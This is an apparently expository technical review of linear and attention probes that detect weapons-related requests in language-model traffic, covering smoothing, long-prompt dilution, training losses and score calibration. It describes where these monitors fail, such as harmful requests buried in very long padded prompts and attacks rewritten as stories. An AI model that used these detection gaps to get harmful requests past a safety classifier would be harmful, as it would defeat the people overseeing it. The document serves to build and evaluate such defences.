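*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the EMA probe to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on each prompt's average activations, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They applied it to new prompts in two ways. The mean probe scored the average activations of the whole prompt. The EMA probe scored each token, smoothed the scores with a = 0.5 and used the highest smoothed score.

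The researchers compared classifiers at low false-positive rates using a log-space AUROC, which is the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving equal weight to the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. A probe that caught 40% of attacks throughout the first range and 80% throughout the second would score 60%, while guessing would score about 2%.

On about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, the exponential moving average (EMA) probe scored between two separate classifiers that need about 2% and 9% of the guarded model's computation. The mean probe scored below a classifier that needs 0.6%. Both probes had the same training, so the difference comes from how they combined the tokens. According to the researchers, dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long prompt, where the harmless remainder outweighs it. Used as the first stage of a cascade, the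 EMA probe reduced the computation of a full-size classifier more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The comparison didn't include a probe with no averaging, so it shows only that a short average performed better than a very long one.

This version of the EMA averaged the scores after the sigmoid, which limits how far one token can raise the average. A single token with a score of 1 among tokens with scores near 0 raises the average to 0.5, and a second one immediately after it raises the average to 0.75. Kramár and colleagues later averaged the logits, which have no upper limit. A token with a logit of 20 among tokens at −4 raises that average to 8, which corresponds to a score of 0.9997. Two EMA probes with the same a can therefore respond very differently to a spike, depending on whether they average scores or logits.

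McKenzie and colleagues got the opposite result in their tests on high-stakes conversations. A probe that took the highest 40-token average in each conversation did worse than three probes that took a plain or weighted average of all the tokens. A probe that took the highest single token also did worse than those three. The gap was small only on MTS Dialog, a set of medical conversations with 86 test cases. The researchers think that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context, while a maximum depends on the most alarming passage.

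Text length probably matters too. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reused the same datasets and reports an average conversation length of about 300 tokens. In the worked example from the previous section, a 40-token harmful passage raises the average logit of a 300-token text by 0.67, nearly six times the standard deviation of that average. In a 3,000-token text, the increase is 1.8 standard deviations, and in a 900,000-token text it is only 0.1. Averaging over all tokens can therefore work well on short conversations but fail on long prompts.

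### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They took requests for help with cyberattacks and surrounded them with code from software repositories, placing each request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. To measure false positives, they padded ordinary coding questions in a similar way. These results are for probes that had seen only shorter prompts in training:

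| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Attacks missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, no averaging | Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Linear, mean | Plain average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, EMA | Highest EMA, with a = 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.6% |

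An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but this doesn't prevent dilution. Suppose that it gives each of 50 harmful tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 500-token prompt, the harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt they get 5%. (In one passage, Kramár and colleagues describe attention probes as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but their results show the reverse.)

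The version without averaging has the opposite problem. It adds up the highest token score from each of several "heads", each with its own learned weights, so a few stray tokens anywhere in 900,000 can raise the total.

The padding alone caused many false alarms. The long harmless prompts contain coding questions from the short set, yet the FPR of the version without averaging rose from 1.9% on the short prompts to 44.0% on the long ones. The FPR rose from 1.0% to 13.6% for the EMA probe and from 0.7% to 1.2% for the rolling attention probe, but fell from 1.1% to 0.5% for the linear mean probe.

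On multi-turn conversations, the EMA probe missed 5% of attacks, compared with 63% for the linear mean probe. But its false positive rate on harmless conversations about cybersecurity was 75%, compared with 8% for the mean. These rates are consistent with 46 and 5 false alarms in a test set of 61 harmless conversations, which is a small sample, though the difference is very large. On the researchers' overall measure, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, the EMA probe's error was 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the mean.

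#### Thresholds and training

These probes are harder to compare than they appear because Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold on short prompts. A maximum score over many positions tends to rise with prompt length, while an average score falls as harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Thresholds chosen on short prompts will therefore be too low for some probes on long prompts and too high for others. Resetting the thresholds on long harmless prompts would have given the EMA probe fewer false alarms and more misses, and could have let the attention probe catch more attacks. The published error rates don't show how large those changes would be.

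In the worked example, resetting the thresholds for longer exchanges increases the apparent advantage of smoothing. Limiting false alarms to 0.1% requires a threshold of about 7.96 without smoothing and −1.01 with a 16-token mean for 900,000-token exchanges, compared with 5.22 and −1.70 for 500-token exchanges. With the higher thresholds, the service would catch the 40-token passage about 1% of the time without smoothing and nearly always with it. These figures assume that scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and real scores may not meet either assumption.

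The two probes were also trained differently. The researchers trained the version without averaging as an ordinary attention probe and then replaced its weighted average with a maximum, whereas they trained the rolling attention probe with its 10-token windows. The rolling probe's lower false positive rate could therefore come from what it learned in training rather than from the smoothing applied in use.

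Another of their results supports this explanation. They also took the probe trained with 10-token windows and used it without them:

| Test | With windows in use | Without windows in use |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| False positives on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 23.0% |
| False positives on short security questions | 6.7% | 12.8% |

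Removing the windows raised the false positive rate (FPR) on long prompts by less than 1 percentage point, whereas the probe trained without them had an FPR of 44%. The percentages are consistent with sets of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, which would mean 7 misses compared with 4, and 10 false alarms compared with 15. Differences that small could be due to chance. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the version with windows had the lower overall error 48% of the time.

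The windows made more difference in a larger version with 20 heads, where removing them raised the false positive rate on long prompts from 1.0% to 6.5% and cut misses from 5.2% to zero. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, so the two columns may come from different training runs.

Whole-prompt averaging can also work on long prompts with the right training data. An attention probe whose training data included long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources. A short window can therefore save training resources as well as reduce noise.

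### Smoothing during training

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's production system, includes a more direct test of smoothing in training. The researchers trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4's activations and compared versions with and without two features: a 16-token sliding-window mean and a loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring positions in an exchange.

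The weighted loss addresses a problem with the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every position. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that passage low scores. The weighted loss multiplies the log loss at each position t by:

w_t = e^(m_t) / (sum of e^(m) over all positions)

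Here m_t is the smoothed logit at position t. (The general formula divides each logit by a temperature, which the researchers set to 1.)

Suppose that three positions have smoothed logits of −4, 0 and 3. Their softmax weights are about 0.001, 0.047 and 0.952. If the exchange is harmful, the average log loss with equal weights is 1.59, mostly because of the first position. The softmax weights reduce it to 0.08 because they put most of the weight on the third position, which the probe scored as harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the softmax weights raise the loss from 1.25 to 2.93. Training with these weights therefore discourages even brief high scores in harmless text, where a single flag would stop the response.

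Smoothing complements the weighted loss, which concentrates on the highest scores and could otherwise concentrate on a single token. With smoothing, the highest score is an average over a window of 16 tokens.

The researchers tested the probes on the same roughly 7,000 attempts to extract weapons information as before, all made by people who had not contributed to the training data. They again set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. An attack succeeded if it produced a harmful answer without ever triggering the probe.

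The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting had the highest attack success rate. Adding either one lowered the rate, and adding both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. That figure may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it after some harmful text had appeared. The probe with both features also did better than probes trained with two losses based on the highest score so far, including one that Anthropic had used for earlier classifiers.

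In a second test, the attack success rate fell as the window grew from one token to about 16, then rose with longer windows. This matches the worked example, where averaging over too many tokens hides short passages. Exchanges in the test set were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the best window could differ for much longer ones.

These experiments show that smoothing during training helps, but they don't isolate the effect of smoothing when the probe is used. The researchers retrained the probe for each comparison and always evaluated it with an EMA, regardless of the training window. They don't report the EMA's weight a or a test of the same trained probe with and without the EMA. They also didn't try training with an EMA, because the sliding window already worked well.

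Like most tests of smoothing, these tests used a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how well smoothing works against attackers who adapt to it. Live attackers did test the finished production system, which includes a smoothed probe. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. This result can't be credited to smoothing because the system also had a second classifier and there was no version without smoothing for comparison.

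### Changing only the smoothing in use

He et al. ran the test that *Constitutional Classifiers++* lacks, changing only the EMA in trained probes for Llama 3.1. They set a to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If scores are independent, these values remove as much noise as averaging over about 19, 6, 3 and 2 tokens. Performance fell each time a increased, for both the sliding-window probe and their own probe, on both biological and chemical weapons data.

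The experiment used log-space AUROC, which covers a range of thresholds, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result. The result is therefore the clearest evidence that smoothing helps at inference. The best coefficient for the exponential moving average (EMA) was the lowest one tested, so even heavier smoothing might have worked better. The experiment also did not include a run without the EMA.

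The total amount of smoothing is uncertain because the paper describes the procedure in two ways. The main text describes applying the EMA to scores already averaged over a 16-token window, while the appendix describes applying it to the raw token scores. If the first description is right, even the version with a = 0.7 had substantial smoothing.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found a = 0.5 best in preliminary experiments, but they scored prompts without responses and averaged after the sigmoid. The weapons exchanges that He and colleagues used averaged about 3,000 tokens, and many of the harmful ones probably contained long harmful passages. Heavy smoothing does best on that kind of harm in the worked example, so 0.1 may not be the right setting for a service where the harmful part could be only a few words.

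### Requiring several windows to agree

He and colleagues designed their probe to reduce false alarms caused by alarming words in harmless text. Like the production probe, it learns from 16-token averages. For each training exchange, it takes the eight highest averages and computes one loss from their mean, instead of a weighted loss over all positions. A harmless exchange therefore produces a low loss only if those eight averages are all low.

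A second part of the loss applies only to harmless exchanges. It discourages isolated peaks by penalising large variation in the window scores, with more weight on the higher scores. Applying the same penalty to harmful exchanges usually made results worse. The researchers think this is because real harm can appear in several separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

The paper reports that the new probe improved the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming baselines, but it doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If a baseline caught 40% of attacks, a gain of 35.55 points would raise that to about 76%, while a relative gain of 35.55% would raise it to only about 54%.

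The gain in detection rate is more likely to be in percentage points, because the paper also reports a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC that is a difference in points, from 65.35 to 82.15 for Llama 3.1. The paper shows the detection rates only in a chart. With either unit, the gain is at a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Ordinary AUROC barely registered the change. On the same data it rose by 0.81 points, from 97.40% to 98.21%.

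The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately. These are log-space AUROCs on biological weapons data, for probes on three models:

| Probe | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Sliding window with weighted loss | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| The same, with the variation penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
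| The same, with the variation penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Most of the gain comes from using the eight highest windows, and the penalty adds 2 to 3 points. The sliding-window probe in the second row is a strong baseline. Hoagy Cunningham, who led its design and evaluation at Anthropic, also co-wrote this paper, so the version tested here is less likely to be unfair.

It isn't clear why averaging the top eight windows helps so much. The windows overlap, so each token belongs to 16 of them. If one token scores 10 and all its neighbours score −4, all 16 windows that contain it average −3.1, so the mean of the top eight equals the single highest. Averaging eight windows therefore reduces the effect of a lone spike almost no further than the 16-token average already does. The gain could come from computing one loss for the whole exchange instead of one at each position, but the researchers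 didn't test that separately. They did find that eight windows worked better than four or 16.

The benefit also depends heavily on the test data. The biological results average two test sets. On the first, which combines the red-team exchanges from *Constitutional Classifiers++* with harmless WildChat conversations, the new probe for Qwen3 scored 94.1%, compared with 86.7% for the sliding-window probe. On the second, a private collection of biology conversations, some of which break the rules, the new probe scored 66.9%, compared with about 35% for the sliding-window probe, a figure inferred from the published averages. Most of the improvement therefore comes from telling harmful biology conversations from harmless ones, which is much harder than telling them from ordinary chat.

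The rolling attention probe did especially badly on that second set. Built on Llama 3.1, it scored 93.4% on the first set but only 19.6% on the biology conversations. The probe was He and colleagues' own version of the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, so differences in implementation may be partly responsible. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a window from tests in which the harmless text is nothing like the harmful text.

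In a comparison of the method's parts on chemical weapons data, the new probe beat the sliding-window probe by only 2 to 3 points. For Llama 3.1, that gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. The gain was more consistent across Qwen3 sizes, at 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.6 for the 14-billion and 3.5 for the 32-billion.

On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, the gain was at most 1.1 points, and some probes that average over the whole text did better. On one set of medical records, for example, the plain average for Llama 3.1 scored 88.5% and the new probe 79.9%. This fits the earlier finding that short windows help less on short texts where the whole context matters.

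### False alarms that smoothing doesn't remove

He et al. tested how the probes handled alarming words in harmless prompts. They had a language model write requests such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections around 64 terms related to biological weapons, and kept 448 that a second model rated clearly innocent. All the probes had lower AUROCs on this set than on the main biological data. The new probe beat the sliding-window probe by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 2.7 for Qwen3. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse on this set, so the weakness isn't limited to probes.

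Long technical conversations remain a problem. When experts discuss a sensitive subject at length, the probe can give high scores to one passage after another, as it would if someone were planning an attack. In one of the researchers' examples, players of *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, ask for strategy advice, and most of the probes they tested treated these requests as harmful.

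Smoothing can make such errors more common because it removes brief fluctuations and keeps whatever persists. Suppose the harmless exchanges in the worked example include a 40-token technical passage whose logits average −1 instead of −4. Without smoothing, the service flags the passage about 4% of the time, because its tokens rarely exceed the threshold of 5.22. With a 16-token mean and a threshold of −1.70, the service flags it more than 90% of the time. To stay within its false-alarm budget, the service would have to raise the smoothed threshold and would then miss more of the faint harm that smoothing is meant to catch. A better solution is to train the probe on more harmless conversations of this kind so that their scores fall. However, He and colleagues point out that false alarms persisted in earlier probes even though their training data already included many harmless technical conversations.

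## Whether a smoothed or running score is still calibrated

Smoothing changes a classifier's scores, so a reliability diagram drawn from the unsmoothed scores doesn't show whether the smoothed ones are calibrated. They usually aren't, even if the originals were. Operators can recalibrate the smoothed scores, but they first have to decide which event the probability refers to.

### What a mid-response score predicts

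Partway through a response, a score can estimate either the chance that the text so far is harmful or the chance that the finished exchange will be. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". That text contains no instructions yet, so a score for harm so far should be low. A score that forecasts the finished exchange should be high if most of the likely continuations are harmful.

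Kavumba and colleagues trained a forecaster in much the same way as ProbGuard, with targets averaged over 16 continuations of each opening, but they used four language models to write the continuations. The target depends on which model writes them. If one model continues an opening harmfully 80% of the time and another 20%, an averaged target of 0.5 is wrong for both.

A simpler method gives every token the label of its finished exchange. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks harmless openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the response turns out to be unsafe. But with enough data, a probe trained with ordinary log loss would learn the average label for each opening, which is the calibrated forecast for the training population.

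In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues deliberately avoid scores that forecast whether an exchange will end in harm. They describe two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary log loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, which is the right forecast because half of the exchanges that begin this way end in harm. (If only 1 in 10,000 did, the right forecast would be 0.0001.) But nothing harmful has happened yet, and a service that stopped responses at 0.5 would stop both exchanges.

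Their softmax-weighted loss favours a low score instead. Suppose that the opening and the continuation are equally long, and that the probe gives the harmful continuation a logit of +4 and the harmless one −4. The average loss over the two exchanges is:

| Score for the shared opening | Ordinary log loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.018 (a logit of −4) | 1.02 | 0.02 |

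With softmax weights, scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as safe adds almost nothing to the training loss. The resulting score may be a good estimate of whether the text so far is harmful, but labels for whole exchanges aren't enough to confirm this because they don't mark where the harm begins.

Common test sets can't separate the two targets either. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a guard can do well from the prompt alone. Kavumba and colleagues tested alarm timing on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. In 91% of them, it was the opening sentence.

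Most services have labels only for finished exchanges, so they can check a score only against the outcome of the exchange. The rest of this section uses that outcome as the target.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as more than one of them has some weight. Suppose that half of a set of exchanges are harmful, and that two classifiers each give 0.8 to 80% of the harmful exchanges and 20% of the harmless ones, and 0.2 to the rest. Each classifier is calibrated. If their errors are independent, the averages look like this:

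| Scores | Average | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 6% |

Two agreeing classifiers provide more evidence than one, but the average stays at 0.8.

A short calculation shows why this happens in general. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts of the outcome y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let A be (p + q)/2. Because p is calibrated, the average of y × p equals the average of p², and the same is true of q. It follows that:

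average of A(y − A) = ¼ × average of (p − q)²

If A were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. Since y − A averages zero over all cases, a positive value means that outcomes tend to exceed A where A is high and fall short of it where A is low.

The gap grows as the forecasts disagree more. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) reports the same tendency when averaging forecasts from a more diverse crowd. For a token classifier, scores that vary more from token to token would produce a more underconfident average.

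The result applies to token scores if each score is a calibrated forecast of the same outcome and the service averages probabilities. For example, if a calibrated forecast rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 at one token, an EMA with a = 0.118 rises only to 0.06, even though half of such exchanges will end in harm. When a forecast falls, the EMA stays too high for a while.

Scores for "harmful so far" don't meet the condition, because each token's score refers to a different event. Uncalibrated scores don't meet it either. If a probe's token scores are too extreme, averaging may bring them closer to the observed rates, but the errors won't necessarily cancel.

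### Averaging logits or probabilities

Averaging logits doesn't avoid underconfidence. In the example with two classifiers, both scores are 0.8, so their logits are equal and the average is still 0.8. The choice between logits and probabilities mainly affects how much extreme tokens influence the result, as in the two versions of the EMA probe.

Suppose a 16-token window contains 15 tokens with a logit of −4 and one with a logit of +80. The mean logit is (15 × (−4) + 80)/16 = 1.25, which the sigmoid turns into 0.78. If the service applies the sigmoid before averaging, the 15 tokens score 0.018 each and the last one scores 1, so the mean is about 0.08. The first result mostly reflects the size of one logit, and the second is close to the share of tokens with high scores, so neither is the probability of harm.

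The problem also occurs in reverse. If 15 tokens have a logit of +4 and one has −80, the mean logit gives 0.22 and the mean probability gives 0.92. One extremely "safe" token can therefore give a harmful passage a low score when logits are averaged. Capping the logits limits this effect. With a cap of ±10, the window with the +80 token would score 0.04 and the one with the −80 token 0.96.

The two averages can also differ widely when the scores are less extreme. If half of the tokens have a logit of −9 and half have −1, the mean logit of −5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, while the mean probability is 13%. Whenever all the logits are below zero, the mean probability is at least as high as the probability computed from the mean logit. A threshold chosen for one kind of average may therefore not work for the other.

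Averaging logits has a practical advantage: a service can apply base-rate and temperature corrections before or after smoothing and get the same result. The base-rate correction adds a constant to every logit, which adds the same constant to the mean. Dividing every logit by a temperature also divides the mean by that temperature.

With probabilities, the order matters. Suppose that every token in window A has a logit of 0, while window B has four tokens at +6 and twelve at −6:

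| Window | Mean probability | Mean probability after correcting each token for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0097 |

Window A looks twice as risky as B before the correction, but B looks almost 100 times as risky as A afterwards. The correction would not change the ranking if the service applied it after averaging the scores.

### What a fully calibrated running forecast would guarantee

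A running forecast could be calibrated in a stronger sense, given everything the classifier has seen so far. In that case, its value at each token would be the true chance of harm given all the earlier scores as well as the current one. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, show that a sequence of forecasts has this property exactly when it is a martingale, provided that the sequence includes the outcome itself as a last step. In a martingale, the expected next value always equals the current one:

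E[p_(t+1) | p_1, …, p_t] = p_t

A forecast can change from one token to the next, but it can't rise or fall predictably. For example, a forecast of 0.2 could have a 40% chance of rising to 0.5 at the next token and a 60% chance of falling to 0, because its expected value would still be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Calibrating the score at each position separately isn't enough to make the scores a martingale. Suppose the two classifiers in the earlier example were one classifier at two positions, and at the second it didn't use the evidence from the first. Its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would be calibrated at both positions, but after a first score of 0.8, the second would average only 0.61. To form a martingale, each new forecast has to use at least the information behind the earlier ones.

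The martingale property limits how often the forecast can ever reach a threshold c. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, give a short proof. Follow each exchange until its forecast first reaches c or the outcome is known, and record the value at that point. Because the forecast is a martingale, these values average the base rate π. Exchanges that reached c contribute at least c each, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so:

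P(forecast ever reaches c) ≤ π / c

This is a form of Ville's inequality, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces to a 1939 PhD thesis.

The forecast also limits the share of false alarms. When it reaches c, the exchange has at least a probability c of ending in harm, so on average at most 1 − c of the flags are false. For the running example, with 100 harmful exchanges among 1,000,000, the limits are:

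| Threshold | Most exchanges flagged | Most false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 11 |

These limits don't depend on the length of an exchange, because a fully calibrated forecast already accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long one. The actual numbers can be lower than the limits, because a forecast may jump well past the threshold in one step. If it went straight from 0.0001 to 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 would flag no more exchanges than a threshold of 0.9.

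The limits do not apply to misses. For example, a forecast that stays at 0.0001 until the outcome is known is perfectly calibrated but never flags anything in time.

Smoothing such a forecast would only delay or remove some of its alarms. The newest value already reflects the earlier ones, so an average mixes it with older forecasts based on less information. An EMA can rise past a threshold only at a token whose own forecast is above it, so the unsmoothed forecast will have raised the alarm at that token or earlier. If the forecast jumps from near zero to 0.5 and stays there, an EMA with a = 0.118 takes 13 tokens to reach a threshold of 0.4.

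The same limits hold for a calibrated score of "harmful so far", as long as the whole exchange counts as harmful once the text so far is harmful. The chance that harm has already occurred can't be higher than the chance that the exchange will end up harmful, so this score reaches c no earlier than the forecast does.

### Why probe scores don't meet the condition

In the worked example from the section on smoothing, the logits of harmless text vary independently around −4. After a token with a logit of +2, the next token still has an expected logit of −4. This predictable fall violates the martingale property. It is also why smoothing helps, because a high score that usually disappears at the next token is mostly noise.

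In that example, half of the harmless 500-token exchanges contain at least one token that scores 0.88 or more. If the scores were a fully calibrated forecast at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, at most 1 in 8,800 exchanges could reach 0.88. Correcting for the base rate lowers 0.88 to about 0.0007 but doesn't solve the problem, because half of the harmless exchanges still reach the corrected score, and under full calibration at most 14% of all exchanges could.

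Training can also cause problems, because probes such as Cunningham and colleagues' are trained with a loss that discourages them from forecasting outcomes. Scores can also drift with position. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their monitor, which uses one threshold throughout. The average of a fully calibrated forecast over all exchanges equals the base rate at every position, so an engineer can check for drift by plotting the average score at each token, counting exchanges that have already ended at their last score.

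Wilkinson and Ferro describe another check, which Nordhaus proposed for forecasts of quantities. The changes from one forecast to the next should average zero and be uncorrelated. In the worked example, the correlation between successive changes is −0.5, because a fall usually follows an upward jump.

An ordinary reliability diagram can miss these failures. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner examined the live win probabilities that ESPN published for 8,276 professional basketball games, looking at the first moment in each game when a team's chance of winning reached 95%. The published probabilities implied that 4.2% of those teams would lose, but 6.5% did. In American football, the gap was smaller, and chance could explain it. An earlier study that compared individual updates with results had found ESPN's basketball forecasts broadly calibrated.

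A safety alarm fires when the score first crosses a threshold, which tends to happen when random error has pushed the score up. The score at that moment can therefore overstate the risk, even if scores of the same size are right on average at a fixed position.

### Recalibrating after smoothing

Since the running score isn't fully calibrated, engineers can instead calibrate the number that triggers the alarm. They first smooth the scores exactly as the deployed system does, including the starting value, and then reduce each exchange to that number. If the service flags an exchange as soon as the smoothed score passes the threshold, the number is the highest smoothed score in the exchange, or running maximum. They then fit a recalibration map, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, from the maximum to the exchange's label, using traffic not used in training.

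This makes the exchange the unit of calibration, so dependence between neighbouring tokens no longer matters. Opoku and Banahene apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Their guarantee allows any dependence between the steps of a run and requires only that whole runs be exchangeable.

Ranjan and Gneiting also average first and correct afterwards. They pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. The average stays the same if both parameters are 1. Setting both to 3 turns averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94, which almost exactly corrects the averages in the example with two classifiers. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the same kind of curve can correct a single forecast.

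The labels have to describe finished exchanges, but a service that stops a response never sees how it would have ended. The service can collect its calibration data in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues measured their production flag rate this way. If flagged responses are too dangerous to let through to users, the service can have the chatbot finish them out of users' sight.

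The recalibrated maximum is a probability for a finished exchange, which is not the same as the probability at the moment of the alarm. Suppose that the classifier in the running example has a smoothed threshold of −1.70, and the service lets every exchange finish:

| Highest smoothed logit | Exchanges | Harmful | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.70 to 0 | 900 | 30 | 3% |
| 0 to 2 | 160 | 36 | 23% |
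| Above 2 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| All flagged | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |

An exchange that has just crossed −1.70 might still rise to any of these levels, so its chance of being harmful is about 8%, which is the alarm's precision. The 3% figure applies to exchanges whose maximum score stays near the threshold. Reviewers who receive exchanges at the first crossing should use the 8%.

The next step is to check the map by length, because a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. Suppose that 900,000 of the daily exchanges have 500 tokens and 100,000 have 5,000, with the same base rate and a 90% detection rate in both groups. If 0.1% of the short harmless exchanges pass the threshold, roughly 1% of the long ones will:

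| Length | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 81 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 tokens | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All | 90 | 1,900 | 4.5% |

A map that ignores length would give flagged exchanges in both groups a risk of 4.5%, about half the true risk for short exchanges and five times the risk for long ones. The engineer can fit separate maps or add the logarithm of the length to Platt scaling as a second input. The final length is unknown during a live exchange, so the engineer has to use the number of tokens so far and fit the map to maxima recorded at the same token counts. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

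The service needs a new calibration map whenever it changes the window, the averaging rule or the guarded model. For example, a map fitted to scores from a 16-token training window would not be valid for the EMA that Cunningham and colleagues use in deployment. In the worked example, a 2-token burst at +6 raises the 16-token mean to −2.75, while the EMA with the same noise reaches −1.78. If the map's slope is 1, applying it to the EMA would make the estimated odds of harm 2.6 times as high as applying it to the 16-token mean. Subtracting a constant from the EMA wouldn't fix the mismatch, because a 40-token passage at +1 takes both averages to about +1.

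Traffic can also change without any change to the system. Opoku and Banahene weight each past run by its similarity to current runs and calculate an effective sample size from the weights w:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 50 of 1,000 labelled exchanges resemble current traffic and have a weight of 1, while the other 950 have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 71. A map fitted to all 1,000 would be based mostly on exchanges unlike those it now scores, so the service should label new exchanges.
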